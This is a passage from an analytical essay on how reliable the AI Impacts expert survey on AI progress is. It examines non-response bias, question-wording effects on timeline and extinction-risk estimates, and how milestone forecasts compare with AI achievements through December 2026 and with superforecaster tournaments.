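The National Research Council describes a related method, in which surveyors ask a random sample of non-respondents a few key questions. These follow-ups tend to be expensive because they also need a high response rate. AI Impacts could offer $500 each to 400 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer the question about extremely bad outcomes. If 60% accepted, the rate the medical journals expect, it would get 240 answers for $120,000, with a margin of error of about six points. That would be enough to detect a selection ratio of 1.5, at which about 27% of non-respondents would give an extremely bad outcome a 10% chance, compared with 38% of respondents.

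## Does publishing AI research make someone a good forecaster?

Even a perfect response rate would not make the respondents' forecasts accurate. Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubts most respondents perform "a careful risk analysis" before they answer. He is surely right, since the median respondent took about 16 minutes to finish the survey, and AI Impacts doesn't ask anyone to back up a prediction. Dietterich would rather fund research that assesses each risk and benefit carefully.

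Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents may lack general forecasting skill, or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI, and they cite earlier work in which experts forecast poorly in their own subjects. They add that respondents disagree so widely on many questions that few of them can be close to the truth. The average of many bad guesses can still be good if the errors cancel out, but averaging can't remove an error that most people share.

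### Small changes in wording, large changes in dates

The wording of ESPAI's questions seems to cause shared errors. For questions about timing, AI Impacts randomly assigns half of the respondents to name years for three set probabilities and the other half to give probabilities for set dates, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The two groups should therefore give the same forecast. In 2023, however, the first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two, and Grace and colleagues don't know which wording gives the more accurate answer.

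The difference also appears in the raw answers, so it is not a product of the curve-fitting. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the median answer gave HLMI an even chance within 20 years when people had to name a year, but only a 30% chance when they had to give a probability for 20 years ahead.

The gap of almost seventy years between the HLMI and FAOL dates is even larger. It also appears in the raw answers, where the median probability for 20 years ahead was 2% for FAOL and 30% for HLMI. Before the FAOL question, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they think will be among the last automated. Grace and colleagues suggest that these examples could have changed people's expectations. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read about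 occupations, or they may have predicted when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

These explanations make the respondents look less confused, but they don't help anyone who wants a date. Adamczewski combined the two questions and got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Respondents still disagreed a lot, with the middle half giving anything from 1% to 60% for 2048. Adamczewski advises against quoting a single year, but of seven academic articles that cited a date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI result and one gave both.

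### Could "5%" mean something far smaller?

Wording might matter even more for extinction. Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways and got answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart. The lower answers came from people who first saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn ESPAI's 5% into 1 in 20 million.

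In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this effect carries over. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they also meant tiny probabilities. Grace knows of only one study that has found the effect, and even if it is real, the lower answers aren't necessarily better. People who have thought a lot about the social impacts of advanced AI have probably compared it with other unlikely events, but their median on the extinction questions was 9%, versus 5% for people who had thought little about it.

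The first two arguments work well against the idea that people round tiny numbers up to 5%, but less well against the idea that a percentage scale stops people from considering tiny numbers at all. The argument about people who have thought more is also weak because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, worry may have led them to think more. The similar answers to ESPAI's four questions about extremely bad outcomes don't help either, because all four ask for percentages.

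AI Impacts could easily test this by giving a random group of respondents the lightning example and the "1 in X" format. Until someone does, the 5% shows that respondents don't dismiss the possibility, but there is little reason to trust the exact figure.

### How the milestone forecasts turned out

AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts are old enough to check. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 tasks about six and a half years later, and judged that AI had achieved 10 of them. The median forecasts implied that it would have achieved about 9 by then.

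Respondents also had some idea of which tasks would come first. AI had achieved none of the 4 tasks they gave less than a 10% chance of being achieved by then, 6 of the 20 they gave 10% to 49%, and 3 of the 7 they gave 50% to 89%. It had also achieved the one task they thought nearly certain, playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker.

Levermore summed up the results with a Brier score, which is the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The median forecasts scored 0.21. They would have scored worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away, or 1.5 times as close.

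That result is respectable, but it isn't much evidence of skill on individual tasks. Someone who gave every task a 28% chance (about 9 in 32) would have scored 0.22. Levermore's method may understate skill because it rounds most forecasts down. Several of the verdicts are also debatable, and Levermore's own range for the number of tasks achieved is 7 to 15.

The 2022 forecasts may be worse than the 2016 ones. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum post about Levermore's analysis, pointed out that the 2022 respondents still placed several milestones about five years away. ChatGPT achieved some of them within months, and the commenter thought AI had clearly achieved at least one before the survey came out. If so, some respondents didn't know what AI could already do, which is a more basic problem than poor forecasting. Each respondent answers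 questions about only a few tasks, often outside their own specialty.

For the 2023 survey, the definitions matter a great deal. The table compares five milestones with what AI could do by December 2026.

| Milestone | Year with a 50% chance, according to the 2023 survey | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics | 2050 | Achieved |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and also come up with the theorems | 2045 | Partly achieved |
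| Carry out a machine learning study and write a conference-quality paper, given one sentence | 2042 | Unclear |
| Find and patch a security flaw in a widely used open-source project | By 2033 | Finding achieved, patching unclear |
| Build a website that handles payments, given specifications | By 2028 | Almost certainly achieved |

The first row is the biggest miss. To meet the definition, a system must be able to take a list of unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reported a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished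 work by Buckmaster and a colleague, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

If Buckmaster is right, human ideas may have given the agents a start. But the milestone requires only one solved problem, and there are others. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an Anthropic model settled the problem, a decades-old question about linear operators, in December 2026.

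The forecast looks even worse under AI Impacts' definition of "feasible", which is that a leading laboratory could do the task in less than a year if it chose to. If OpenAI's solution counts, the task was feasible by late 2025, about two years after the survey rather than the forecast 27.

Solving famous problems doesn't fully meet the second milestone, because humans had already posed those problems. The paper-writing milestone is harder to judge. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. But Claude worked under human supervision, and the milestone allows no help beyond one sentence.

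Infosecurity Magazine (November 2026), in "Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes", reported that Anthropic's public list of security flaws found by AI had 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. AI can clearly find flaws, but these figures don't show who wrote the patches. The payment website is easier to judge, since 404 Media (October 2026), in "Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...", described mostly functional AI-written clones of Microsoft Office and Adobe products, which are much bigger projects.

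These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the respondents. By December 2026, a forecast of 2050 can turn out too late but can't yet turn out too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which makes its own comparison of the survey's forecasts with events, explains that a 50% date should be too early about as often as too late, so a single early arrival doesn't refute it. Even so, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. That gap was certainly wrong, because counting back from the mathematics result would put the novel in 2006.

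### Did trained forecasters do better?

If AI researchers aren't good forecasters, the obvious people to ask are superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

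The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than expected on three tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which makes new forecasts every month. Its experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, all chosen by the institute for their standing. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters answer the same questions. LEAP includes kinds of people that ESPAI could miss, but readers have to trust the institute's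 judgment of who counts as an expert, which AI Impacts wanted to avoid.

Choosing eminent people didn't prevent large errors. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader replied that the jump was smaller than it looked, because the four leading models before GPT-5.2 had each solved only one of the 15 problems but had together solved three, and GPT-5.2 solved five. That is a fair point, but the 2030 forecast was still far too low.

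LEAP also offers some evidence on whether AI researchers have special insight. The institute made 408 comparisons between the forecasts of different kinds of experts, and only 7.8% showed a significant difference, little more than the 5% expected by chance. If computer scientists and economists make nearly the same forecasts, neither group can be much more accurate than the other.

People have done better over short periods. AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the end of 2024 about AI progress in 2025 (*How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, 2025). Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were fairly close on most of the other tests but 20 percentage points too low on one called Cybench, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The errors grow over longer periods.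 Only 23% of LEAP's experts expected AI to master FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and models reached 94% by September 2026.

In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. So AI expertise seems to have helped more than general forecasting skill in this period. But progress was fast throughout those 18 months, which favored people who usually expect fast progress, and they might have come last if it had stalled.

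### From capabilities to extinction

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the AI experts gave 3%. The superforecasters were also less accurate about AI progress. That may be a reason to trust the experts' higher estimate, though people who underestimate AI's abilities don't necessarily underestimate its dangers.

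This is a weak reason, because timing can explain only part of the gap. If the superforecasters gave dangerously capable AI only a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, raising that to near certainty would double their estimate to 0.76%, still far below 3%. The rest of the gap comes from how dangerous they think such AI would be once it exists, which test scores can't settle.

Timing matters even less for ESPAI's 5%, because the question tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. Faster progress might make a bad outcome more likely by leaving less time for safety work, or less likely by providing better tools for it. So the errors about capabilities are a reason to be less confident in the 5%, but they don't show whether it is too high or too low. Levermore also found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over longer periods.

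### Forecasts and opinions

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates that call for more careful analysis. Grace still defends the survey, arguing that governments can't avoid guessing about a technology's benefits and harms when they decide whether to speed it up or regulate it. In Grace's view, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. This is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Dietterich, who wants better analysis instead of more guesses.

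The survey can also be used to check whether people who work in AI worry about existential risk. Grace says people have often assumed that none of them do, which would be a good reason for the public to relax. Testing that assumption doesn't require forecasting skill, because respondents only have to report what they think. Some of the relevant answers don't involve probabilities. In 2023, 70% said society should prioritize AI safety research more, up from 49% in 2016, according to Grace and colleagues. And 54% said Stuart Russell's worry about advanced AI, that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", was a very important problem or among the most important in the field.

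When AI Impacts asked the same respondents how far concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".
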